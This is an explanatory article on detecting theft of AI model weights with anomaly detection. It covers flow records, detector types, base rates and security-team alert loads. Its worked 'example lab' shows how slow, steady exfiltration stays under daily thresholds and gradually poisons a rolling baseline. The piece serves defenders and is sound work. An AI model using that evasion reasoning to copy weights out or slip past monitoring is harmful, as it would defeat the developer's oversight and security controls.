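# Machine-learning anomaly detection against the theft of AI model weights

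## What a thief of model weights must move, and what the defender can see

Machine-learning anomaly detection is a computer security technique in which software learns what normal activity looks like on a network, in a cloud account or among a company's staff accounts, and flags anything unusual. The older approach, signature detection, compares activity with descriptions of known attacks, so it tends to miss attacks that nobody has described yet. AI developers use both to protect, among other things, the weights of their models, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. The February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists automated anomaly detection among ten notable controls that protect the company's model weights.

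How much anomaly detection software can catch depends on what a theft looks like to the defender, which depends on what the thief must move.

### The weights and their copies

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them over weeks or months until the output is good. The trained weights are stored in files, and anyone who has those files can run the model on suitable hardware.

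The size of the files is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up. A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 1 TB at 8 bits, usually with some loss of precision. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that AI data centres have moved towards both formats. Developers seldom publish the number of weights in their leading models, but Anthropic writes of "multi-terabyte model weights". In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) put the most advanced models in the terabytes and expected them to grow.

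A thief who takes these files avoids nearly all the expense of making them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding the work of gathering data and improving algorithms. Running a model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

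Theft raises safety concerns as well as financial ones. A developer that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse and refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out that a thief who runs the model on outside machines escapes that monitoring and can question the model for as long as they like. The developer also cannot recall a leaked file. RAND counted one case by 2024, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

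Theft of weights differs from distillation, in which someone sends a model a large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that US security agencies say China-based AI companies do this to American models. Distillation produces an imitation of the model without moving the weight file. The questions arrive as ordinary customer traffic, so a defender looks for distillation in the record of questions and answers.

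A developer must protect many copies of the weights, which is harder than guarding one. The storage system holds the master files. During training, the weights also sit in the fast memory attached to the accelerators (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic), and the cluster regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots from which training can resume after a fault. Checkpoints are necessary because faults are frequent. Guo and Tomlinson describe data centres so dense that hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. Once the model is in service, every group of machines that answers customers must load its own copy. There are more copies in backups, in training runs spread over several data centres, where model data crosses long-distance links, and at partner companies that host the model on their own clouds.

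### Four stages, four kinds of trace

A theft over the network usually has four stages: the thief enters, moves between systems, reaches the weights file, and copies it out. Anthropic lists six "attack vectors" that fit this order. Four are points of entry: employees' laptops and phones, suppliers' software, the physical offices, and cloud servers that face the internet. The fifth is privilege escalation, in which an intruder with limited access gains more. The last is exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of the owner's control.

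Entry leaves traces on devices and login systems, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar machine or a program that no laptop in the company has run before. Small teams can manage this stage. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. But entry alone doesn't give a thief the weights. A recruiter's or accountant's laptop has no reason to connect to the training cluster, and an intruder who starts there must move to other systems to reach the weights.

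A thief's movement through the network shows up as connections between machines that do not normally communicate, and as accounts that suddenly acquire or use new permissions. The defender can make these traces easier to spot by restricting normal activity, since an attempt to make a forbidden connection has few innocent explanations. Anthropic divides its network into segments and runs automatic tests to check that forbidden connections between machines are blocked.

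The thief then has to read the file, and a storage system can log every read. An Anthropic employee who wants access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. This process records who requested access, who approved it and why, which an investigator can compare with what happened next. Theft is harder to detect when the thief controls a machine that routinely loads the weights, because the thief's reads look like the machine's normal ones. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted read access to the full weights, so a developer can instead provide an interface that runs the model and resists copying of the weights. Anthropic also uses honeypots, which are decoys that no legitimate user has reason to access.

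The file's size matters most when the thief takes it out, and how much the transfer stands out depends greatly on where the defender looks. A 2 TB transfer is unremarkable inside a training cluster, where accelerators exchange data constantly and in bursts, and checkpoints move to and from storage. Guo and Tomlinson regard the complexity and speed of this traffic as a serious obstacle to logging and real-time anomaly detection. Far less data needs to leave the building. Guo and Tomlinson call monitoring and logging essential at data transfer nodes, the gateway machines that handle bulk traffic between internal storage and the outside. Security engineers use the term "egress" for data leaving a defined environment, such as the servers that hold the weights.

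Some thefts produce no egress of this kind. Stealing a disk leaves an empty slot and perhaps a record of a door being opened. A copy from one cloud account to another may stay within the provider's systems, so the customer has to look for it in the log of administrative commands.

### What a flow record contains

The basic evidence that data has left a network is the network flow record. A router, a firewall or a cloud provider's network writes one for each exchange between two machines. It lists the two addresses, the port numbers (which suggest the type of service), the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes, but not the content of the exchange. A record might show that a storage server sent 75 megabytes to an outside address between 02:10 and 02:20, on the port used for web traffic.

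Network equipment commonly starts a new record for a long connection every few minutes. A transfer that lasts for days is therefore split across hundreds or thousands of records, which a person or program has to add up to get the total.

Encryption hides the content of each packet, so an observer on the network path cannot tell a weight file from a video. The observer can still see when the packet was sent and read its destination address, which the network needs to deliver it. The amount of data also remains visible, because encrypted data takes up about as much room as the original. A company can decrypt some of its own traffic at the edge of its network for inspection, but this does not help much if the thief has already encrypted the file.

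Of the three remaining clues, destination is the weakest, because a thief can send data through an intermediate machine or to a large commercial cloud that the company uses every day. The thief also controls the timing. Volume is harder to disguise, because even if a thief shrinks the file somewhat or divides it among many connections, all the remaining data must cross the boundary if it leaves by the network.

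### Detection, prevention and their errors

Anthropic classes its controls as preventive (blocking an attack before it succeeds), detective (identifying an attack in progress) or responsive (containing the damage). Most of the ten controls it lists are preventive, including hardware login keys, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and a ban on writing weights to external storage. Central monitoring is detective. Limits on outbound bandwidth are both preventive and detective, since they slow a theft down and make it easier to notice. A purely detective control stops nothing by itself. It helps only if the alarm comes early enough and somebody acts on it, so dwell time (the time between an intruder's entry and discovery) matters as much as accuracy.

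Most anomaly detectors score how unusual each event is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An event may be a login, a connection or a day's total traffic. Each event has four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious event | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless event | False alarm | Correct pass |

The detection rate is the share of malicious events that the detector flags (hits divided by hits plus misses). The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags (false alarms divided by all harmless events). The chance that a particular alarm is real depends on both rates and on how rare attacks are. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a company gets fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. To improve both rates at once, it needs a better way of scoring events or better data.

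The defences a developer needs depend on the attackers it faces. RAND grades defences on five security levels, according to the attackers they can probably stop: amateurs at level 1, professionals making opportunistic attempts at level 2, criminal syndicates and insiders at level 3, the standard operations of leading state hackers at level 4, and those states' top-priority operations at level 5. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 5 December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments place both companies at or below level 3. That is consistent with Anthropic's stated aims for its current protections, which do not include stopping nation-state attackers with novel techniques or "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

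### The example lab

Real developers do not publish their traffic figures, so the calculations here use a fictional AI company, the example lab, with 2 TB of weights. Its legitimate egress averages 1 TB (1,000 GB) a day. The daily total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 GB, so it falls between 980 and 1,020 GB on about two days in three. A real company's traffic would be much less regular because of weekends, product launches and occasional very large, unannounced uploads.

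Suppose the lab raises an alarm on any day above 1,040 GB. About 2.3% of harmless days will exceed that threshold by chance, causing about eight false alarms a year. A thief who adds 50 GB a day will set off the alarm on about 69% of days. If the lab moves the threshold to 1,060 GB, false alarms fall to roughly one every two years, but the same thief sets off the alarm on only 31% of days.

The traffic a thief adds each day depends on the transfer rate he chooses. The time needed to move two terabytes is 16 trillion bits divided by that rate.

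| Transfer rate | Time to move 2 TB | Added egress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | about 27 minutes | 2,000 GB, all at once |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | about 1,080 GB a day |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | about 10.8 GB a day |

At the top rate, the traffic is very conspicuous, but the thief may finish before anyone reads the alarm. At 100 Mbit/s, the theft roughly doubles the lab's outbound traffic for two days. At 1 Mbit/s, slower than most home connections, it adds about half a standard deviation to the daily total, and each ten-minute flow record would show about 75 megabytes.

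RAND's claim that the size of frontier models makes their theft "easier to monitor or prevent" is a technical assumption, not a finding. Anthropic hopes to turn size into "a security advantage" by limiting outbound traffic, though in 2025 it called its controls preliminary. The theft in the bottom row of the table gives some reason for doubt, because no single day of it looks unusual. But the thief must go undetected for 185 days in a row, so it is unclear whether the file's size helps the defender or only makes the theft take longer.

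## How anomaly detectors learn what normal traffic looks like

Whether a detector flags 75 megabytes leaving every ten minutes depends on its baseline, the learned picture of normal activity that it compares with new activity. The approach goes back to Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, who proposed in 1987 that software could recognise intrusions because malicious activity looks different from normal use. In her model, the software keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, checks new log entries against it, reports large departures and continually updates the profile. SRI later built NIDES, a system that did this in real time and also used rules describing known types of intrusion.

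Anomaly detection assumes both that malicious activity is anomalous and that anomalies are malicious, according to lecture slides from Stanford. The detector misses an attack that looks like normal traffic, and it raises a false alarm when harmless traffic looks unusual.

### Anomalies, outliers and attacks

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. If p(x) is the probability density of normal data at the point x, the anomalies are the points where p(x) falls below a small threshold. Nobody knows the true p for a company's network, so every detector has to estimate it or find a substitute.

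Some researchers reserve "anomaly" for something that a different process produced, and use "outlier" for a rare product of the normal process. In a collection of cat pictures, a dog is an anomaly and a cat of a very rare breed is an outlier. Whether something is an attack depends instead on what someone is trying to do and whether they have permission.

Outliers, anomalies and attacks do not always coincide. If the example lab sends out 1,050 GB one day, which happens by chance about twice a year, that day is an outlier, but nothing is wrong. The Stanford slides describe an account that fails to log in 10,000 times. The cause might be someone guessing passwords, or a script still using a password that its owner has changed. The script is an anomaly in the narrow sense, but it is harmless. The thief who takes 10.8 GB a day is carrying out an attack, but no day's traffic is unusual.

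### How data becomes a score

A detector works on numbers, so someone first has to choose which measurements, or features, describe the activity. For a network connection, these might be the bytes sent, the duration and the number of packets. The main families of detector differ in how they turn these features into a score and in the training data they need.

The simplest method is the statistical profile, which stores the average and standard deviation of each feature and scores a new value by its distance from the average. A day of 1,040 GB at the example lab is two standard deviations above the average, so it scores 2. A profile needs only a few weeks of history from the machine or account being monitored, and nobody has to label the data as harmless or malicious. But it can miss unusual combinations of individually normal values, such as a normal amount of data going to fewer destinations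 than is usual for that amount.

Density methods compare several features at once and count how many other records lie near a new one. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), for example, describes a detector that sorts flow records into clusters and treats the small clusters as suspicious, on the assumption that most harmless traffic falls into one large cluster. An isolation forest instead picks a feature at random, splits the records at a random value, and repeats until each record is alone. Unusual records tend to need few splits, so the algorithm averages the number of splits over many random trees and gives the highest anomaly scores to the records with the lowest averages. Both methods can learn from unlabelled data as long as nearly all of it is normal. A theft divided into thousands of similar connections is hard for either method to detect, since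 those connections may form a dense cluster of their own.

Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The middle layer is too small to copy everything, so the network learns to exploit regularities in the data. Suppose that a machine's bytes, connections and destinations, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, always rise and fall together. An autoencoder can then store all three as a single number and reproduce an input such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) exactly. But if it receives (0.9, 0.2, 0.2), a lot of data over few connections, the closest output it can return is about (0.43, 0.43, 0.43). The anomaly score is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between input and output, which here is 0.33.

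Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) built Kitsune, a detector of this kind that is light enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. For each packet, Kitsune calculates 115 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two machines. It divides these among many small autoencoders, each with at most seven inputs, and a final autoencoder combines their errors into one score. The alarm threshold is the largest score from training, multiplied by a sensitivity factor of at least 1. Kitsune needs no labels, but its training traffic should be free of attacks, and a single unusual packet during training can permanently raise the threshold. Its statistics cover five time windows, the longest about a minute, so they don't measure how much a machine has sent over the past day.

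Supervised classifiers learn from examples of both harmless and malicious traffic, and their score estimates how likely a new example is to be malicious. The detector in *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) picks out traffic from I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, then sorts it into theft and legitimate use. Classifiers can be very good at recognising what they have trained on, but *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) points out that they depend heavily on how representative the training data is. Mirsky and colleagues add that labelling is expensive, that normal traffic differs from one network to the next, and that nobody can collect every kind of attack in advance. This problem is especially serious for model weights, because RAND had counted only one or two irreversible leaks of leading models by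 2024. A lab that wants a classifier for weight theft will probably have to stage the thefts itself.

The remaining detectors model the order of events or the connections between machines. A sequence model learns to predict the next event from previous ones and gives high scores to events it rated as unlikely. It needs long logs in the correct order. A graph model represents machines as points and their connections as lines, so it is well suited to spotting an intruder's movement between systems. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review, describes a graph model called Anomal-E that learns a numerical summary of network traffic without attack labels, then passes it to a standard detector such as an isolation forest. According to the review, making such models robust when they are trained on one dataset and used on another remains an open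 problem.

### An egress detector for the example lab

The example lab can build a useful detector from a statistical profile alone. To make its traffic a little more realistic, suppose it sends out 1,060 GB on a typical weekday and 850 GB on a typical Saturday or Sunday, which still averages 1,000 GB a day. The standard deviation of 20 GB now measures variation around those two figures.

The lab starts by choosing a feature. A sensible choice is the total number of bytes that leave the servers holding the weights each day, calculated from flow records, because a thief cannot avoid increasing it. Daily totals also smooth out the bursts that would set off a minute-by-minute detector.

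Next, the lab removes the weekly pattern by calculating a separate expected total for each day of the week, using the median of the last eight Mondays, the last eight Tuesdays and so on. The median works better than the average because one strange day hardly moves it. If the lab treated all days alike, the difference between weekdays and weekends would raise the standard deviation to about 97 GB, and a thief who took 150 GB on a Saturday would bring that day's total to 1,000 GB, exactly the lab's average. Ruff and colleagues call this a contextual anomaly, a value that is normal in general but abnormal for its time or place.

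The residual is the day's actual total minus the expected total, the part of the traffic that the weekly pattern doesn't explain. A Tuesday with 1,085 GB has a residual of 25 GB, or 1.25 standard deviations. The lab sets its threshold at three standard deviations, or 60 GB, which again means about one false alarm every two years. The table shows how the detector performs on a Tuesday, assuming the expected total is exact.

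| Extra traffic | Typical total | Typical residual | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,060 GB | 0 GB | 0.13% |
| 5 GB | 1,065 GB | 5 GB | 0.3% |
| 150 GB | 1,210 GB | 150 GB | more than 99.99% |

The detector will almost certainly catch a thief who takes 150 GB in a day. It could miss only if the rest of the lab's traffic were at least 90 GB below normal that day. But an engineer who sends 150 GB of data to a new partner sets off the same alarm, and the lab can't tell from the residual which of the two happened. If a thief takes only 5 GB in a day, the alarm is about twice as likely to sound as on an ordinary day, but it still almost never does. To catch that thief, the lab must add up evidence over many days.

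The lab has to retrain the detector because its business changes. Each week it drops the oldest day from each median and adds the newest. A thief can exploit this by taking 5 GB every day, because after eight weeks every day in the baseline includes the theft and the typical residual returns to zero. The lab can reduce this risk by keeping an older baseline for comparison, and by leaving any day that raised an alarm out of the training data until somebody has explained it.

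### Two designs for catching data theft

Flagging connections to outside addresses that a company rarely contacts fails as a way to find stolen data, because normal traffic includes too many such addresses. In *Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection*, Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues (2016) found roughly two million outside addresses with only one connection in a single day on a network of about 10,000 machines, partly because cloud services use so many addresses.

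One detection system ranks machines by how suspicious their outbound traffic looks, so that an analyst can start at the top of the list. For each machine, it records the megabytes uploaded, the number of connections and the number of outside addresses contacted each day. It rescales these features so that none dominates the others, then calculates three scores. The first is the machine's distance from the average of all machines that day. The second is how much the machine has changed relative to its own median over the previous two weeks. The third is how unusual the direction of that change is. For instance, connections and destinations normally rise and fall together, so a machine that makes more connections to fewer destinations gets a high score. The system then ranks the machines by a weighted sum of the three scores.

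In one test, Marchetti and colleagues added a 40 GB upload to the records of a machine that normally sent about 6.4 MB a day. The machine then ranked first, above two that had uploaded 46 GB and 47 GB. It ranked first mainly because of its second score, which was high because the upload was about 6,250 times the machine's usual volume. The third score cannot exceed 1, so it barely affected the ranking of the top few machines.

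This design is well suited to catching a thief who sends the weights out through a recruiter's laptop, but much less suited to catching one who uses a busy gateway. If all of the example lab's traffic leaves through one machine, 150 GB of extra data on a weekday is a rise of only 14%. Marchetti and colleagues found that sorting machines by volume usually worked better for the heaviest uploaders. Their system produced its list only once a day, and in 2017 Colajanni, Guido and Marchetti followed it with a version that monitors machines online.

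*Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai, 2017) deals with much smaller leaks. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses, and companies can rarely block it without breaking other things. Malware can hide a piece of stolen data in the name it looks up, and whoever runs the domain's name server receives it. Thieves have used this method to steal credit card data from shops.

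The detector groups DNS lookups by domain so it can combine evidence from many machines over several hours. In the main test, it examined the previous six hours of lookups every hour. It calculated six features for each domain: the randomness of the characters in the names, the share of lookups that ask for ordinary network addresses, the number of different names, the ratio of different names to lookups, the length of the names, and how much of each name consists of an English word. An isolation forest, trained on a day of traffic presumed to be clean, then scored each domain. Nadler and colleagues set the threshold so that about one harmless domain in 50,000 would exceed it, and the system blocks any domain that does. Some antivirus products also send data through DNS, so a security expert has to list them as exceptions first.

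The method assumes that the thief uses a single domain that serves no legitimate purpose. Its worst-case delay is about six hours. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) proposes a real-time method because a lot of data can escape before an offline detector reacts. DNS is a poor route for stealing weights. A lookup carries at most 255 bytes, which is enough for a password or an access key, but moving 2 TB would take at least 7.8 billion lookups. That is more than nine days' worth of all the lookups in Nadler and colleagues' dataset, which covered at least 100,000 users.

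### Foundation models for network traffic

Developers train some recent detectors with a method taken from language models. They first train a network foundation model on a large amount of unlabelled traffic, for example by having it predict hidden bytes. The model can then convert any connection into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture the connection's important characteristics. For a particular job, developers train a smaller model on these embeddings or adjust the foundation model itself. *Talk Like a Packet* (Mayhoub, Foh and colleagues, 2026) found that such models perform well with few labelled examples on tasks such as classifying traffic and predicting its characteristics.

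*NetVAD* (Fürst, Levi and Steindl, 2026) applied the idea to anomaly detection. It took embeddings from an existing foundation model, netFound, and trained an autoencoder to reconstruct those of harmless traffic. It left out network addresses, port numbers and timestamps because the attacks in common test datasets come from a few fixed machines, and a detector can get good results by memorising their addresses. Training needed no attacks, but setting the alarm threshold used 2,000 attack flows and 1,287 harmless ones. The paper suggests that a company without labelled attacks could set the threshold from the reconstruction errors on harmless traffic.

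The foundation model helped a great deal; the same design performed far worse when trained from scratch. But NetVAD missed nearly all the single-packet scans, because such simple traffic is easy to reconstruct. It might also miss a long upload at a steady rate, because that traffic is very regular too, though the test data had no category for bulk theft. NetVAD also scores each flow separately, so the example lab would still need something else to add up the day's total.

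There is also some doubt about how much these models learn. In *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025) examined four of them, including netFound, and found that embeddings of different flows were often very similar. Their average cosine similarity was 0.86, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The models were also sensitive to the contents of packets, which encryption usually hides. Some of this seems fixable, because spreading the embeddings out improved performance considerably without changing the models' architecture.

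### Signatures, content matching and allow-lists

Anomaly detection is one of several ways to recognise a theft, and the others don't need to learn what normal activity looks like. Alarms from signature detection are easier to interpret because they include the name of a known attack, but signature detection may miss a thief who uses new tools and ordinary encrypted web connections.

Data-loss prevention software often inspects outgoing data for material that the company has marked as sensitive. Marchetti and colleagues object to an earlier system of this type because it only works if the thief sends the data unencrypted. Weights would otherwise seem well suited to this method, since the developer knows exactly what is in the file.

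An allow-list specifies what is permitted, such as certain programs or destinations, and blocks or flags everything else. Its weakness is that entries can be too broad. Marchetti and colleagues considered exempting the large cloud providers from suspicion, but rejected this because an attacker can easily open an account with one of them.

A narrow allow-list can make a learned detector much more sensitive, because it leaves less variation in the traffic. Suppose the example lab restricted its weight servers to a few destinations and the standard deviation fell from 20 GB to 2 GB. A threshold of three standard deviations would then be 6 GB, and a thief taking 5 GB a day would set off the alarm on about 31% of days, up from 0.3%.

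## False alarms and the rarity of real intrusions

Whether to believe an alarm depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious. When thefts are rare enough, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

### Bayes' rule and Axelsson's argument

Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, follows from Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

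precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

In Bayes' rule, the numerator is the share of all events that are both malicious and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged. The rule is often easier to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by d/f, where d is the fraction of malicious events the detector flags and f is the fraction of harmless ones it flags. A detector that catches 90% of malicious events and flags 0.1% of harmless ones multiplies the odds by 900. Its alarms are strong evidence, but the odds of an attack after an alarm still depend on how low they were before it.

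Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which expands a 1999 conference paper, applies the base-rate fallacy to computer security. Axelsson first gives a medical example, in which a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

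Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a few dozen users that logs a million audit records a day. Two intrusions are attempted each day, and each affects ten records, so 20 of the million records are intrusive. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 raises 20 true alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of about two-thirds. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records, precision falls to 58%. But if it catches all of them and wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, it raises 1,000 false alarms, and precision falls to about 2%. The false positive rate therefore limits the detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does.

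How much precision a person needs is less certain. Axelsson assumed that a security officer might tolerate half the alarms being false, and thought even that was generous. He relied on studies of people running power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet run such studies in computer security. Later experiments give him some support. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which two groups judged simulated alarms, 32% of them real. The group that had trained with a 52% base rate caught more attacks, and wrongly flagged harmless activity less often, than the group that had trained with a 12% base rate.

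Axelsson also compared his requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high, while a few of the other systems came close to meeting the requirement. However, he had only one study of anomaly detectors, and he said proving that detectors could never meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they could. He also conceded that his example suits quick attacks best. An impostor who uses a stolen account for weeks leaves traces in far more than ten records, and a detector might do better by judging them together. He called the question of how much data to judge at once the "unit of analysis problem".

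### The same theft, counted by flow and by machine

The example lab could choose to score each network flow record separately. Suppose its network produces 10 million records a day, 100 of which belong to a theft. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, for a precision of about 0.9%. At ten minutes per alarm, the lab would need about 210 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

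The lab could instead give each of its 2,000 machines one score a day. At the same rates, it would get about two false alarms a day, which one person can easily investigate. But the flow example assumed a theft was in progress. Suppose that a theft is under way on one machine on one day in a thousand. Over 1,000 days, the lab can expect about 2,000 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, a precision of about 0.045%. An alarm raises the chance that a thief is using that machine from one in 2 million to about one in 2,200, but few companies would interrupt a training run over a chance that small.

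The next table uses the same intrusion rate in every row so that the comparison is fair. The last row shows the lab's daily egress detector against a thief who takes 150 GB in a day.

| What the detector scores | Scores a day | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flow | 10 million | 10,000 a day | 0.0009% |
| Each machine, daily | 2,000 | 2 a day | 0.045% |
| The whole lab's egress, daily | 1 | about one every two years | 43% |

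Scoring larger units helps a lot because it cuts the workload and makes each alarm more believable. But the last figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the thief takes 5 GB instead of 150 GB, the detector rarely catches the theft, and precision falls to about 0.2%. One large, harmless but unannounced upload by the lab each month would add 33 false alarms over the 1,000 days and reduce precision against the 150 GB thief to about 3%.

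The unit of analysis determines the workload, but how much anyone should trust an alarm still depends on how rare thefts are. The assumed rate of one day in a thousand is a guess. If thefts were ten times rarer, the first two precision figures would be about ten times lower, and better counting would not change that.

### What security analysts face

A security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, usually investigates the alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 20 SOC staff. A common view among them was that most "false positives" are really benign triggers, alarms that correctly match what the detector is designed to flag but have a legitimate explanation. An alarm about an outdated version of Java is a benign trigger if the company knowingly keeps that version for an old system. When the example lab's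 engineer sends 150 GB to a new partner, the alarm is also a benign trigger, and only somebody who knows about the partner can dismiss it.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has a nine-member security operations center. Between 2018 and 2022, the center's network monitoring system raised more than 115 million alerts, from 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% of them were associated with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers. Individual attacks were even rarer, because one attack can set off many alerts. A break-in to a database server in November 2021 produced more than 1,000. These alerts came from written rules, so the rarity of real attacks is a problem for rule-based detection as well as machine learning.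 The network is unusually open because researchers connect to it from all over the world, and a company with a closed network might see fewer failed attacks.

Network alerts also could not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks from that period. A team that silences its noisiest detectors to save work may therefore miss attacks that it was barely catching.

Security teams leave many alerts uninvestigated, though recent estimates of the share vary. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports an average of 28%, from a Prophet Security survey of 250 security professionals. In the same survey, 60% said that an uninvestigated alert had later turned into a serious incident. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) gives a figure of nearly half, citing the institute's 2025 survey. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than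 Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a study in which the average organisation had seven people handling 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. If those seven people each worked an eight-hour day, they would have about 47 seconds per alert to investigate them all.

Some of these figures come from sources with a commercial interest. Crogl, which sponsored the study with 4,330 alerts, sells AI for security operations. The surveys also combine very different kinds of alert, and respondents may differ on whether closing an alert after a glance counts as investigating it. But the staffing figures make a large backlog easy to believe. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that a fully staffed SOC most commonly has two to ten people. The SANS Institute calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 alerts would take nearly 94 analysts working without breaks.

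### Alarm budgets and combined signals

Some of this work is avoidable. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules for security operations centers (SOCs), found that rules cause significantly more work if they do not limit repeated alerts or do not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that look for more general characteristics also cause more work, though people write them that way to catch more attacks.

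A company can limit the work by fixing the number of alarms it investigates each day. It ranks machines or accounts by anomaly score and starts at the top, as with Marchetti and colleagues' list of suspicious uploaders. This guarantees that the most suspicious activity gets proper attention, but almost all investigations will still find no thief because theft is so rare. If the example lab always investigates ten machines a day and suffers one day of theft in a thousand, at most one investigation in 10,000 can find a thief, however good the ranking is. The limit works better as a maximum than as a quota, so that the team can investigate nothing on a quiet day. With a limit of ten, the team will still miss a thief whose machine ranks eleventh.

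Combining independent signals addresses the problem more directly, because each new signal multiplies the odds that an alarm is real. Suppose the example lab adds a second daily detector for its 2,000 machines, such as one that looks for unusual logins, with the same 90% detection rate and 0.1% false positive rate. The lab investigates only when both detectors flag the same machine on the same day. If their mistakes are independent, this happens falsely about once in 500 days. Precision rises from 0.045% to about 29%, while the detection rate falls only from 90% to 81%.

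In practice, the two detectors' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. An engineer who starts a new project may log in at odd hours, use a new machine and upload a lot of data, all on the same day. If one in ten of the first detector's false alarms also sets off the second, the lab gets one false alarm every five days, and precision is only 0.4%. Adding a detector helps to the extent that its mistakes are different. Requiring both detectors to agree also means missing any theft that only one of them can detect.

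*Finding Harmony in the Noise* (Roelofs, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) describes a system tried at the Dutch bank ING, which has more than 50,000 employees. The system groups alerts from four security products by user and day, and a classifier then decides whether each group looks like an attack. In August 2021 the four products produced 49,613 alerts, or about 1,600 a day. In routine use, the combined system typically raises two or three a day.

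The saving in work is impressive, but the evidence that the system detects attacks is much weaker. It found all 592 attacks in its validation data with two false positives, but an algorithm had generated most of those attacks from a handful of real ones. The bank's red team, staff who imitate attackers, had supplied only 12 user-days of attack data for training and validation. The separate test data had four user-days, all from one exercise on one workstation. Two or three alerts a day also add up to about 900 a year, and most of those are still false unless the bank has hundreds of compromised users a year.

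### AI systems that investigate alarms

An analyst who receives an alarm looks for other evidence, such as who owns the machine, what else it did that day and whether anyone approved the transfer. AI systems based on language models now do some of this work, acting as a second detector that examines only the first one's alarms. If the second detector passes on a share r of real alarms and a share q of false ones, it multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by r/q. If r and q are equal, it discards the same share of real and false alarms, and precision stays the same. Precision also stays the same if it passes on every alarm with a helpful summary, but each alarm then takes less time to check.

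*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent (a language model that can use tools) at Amazon Web Services on 794 cases, most of them attacks replayed in real cloud environments. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. The company estimates that experienced analysts under time pressure recognise 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms.

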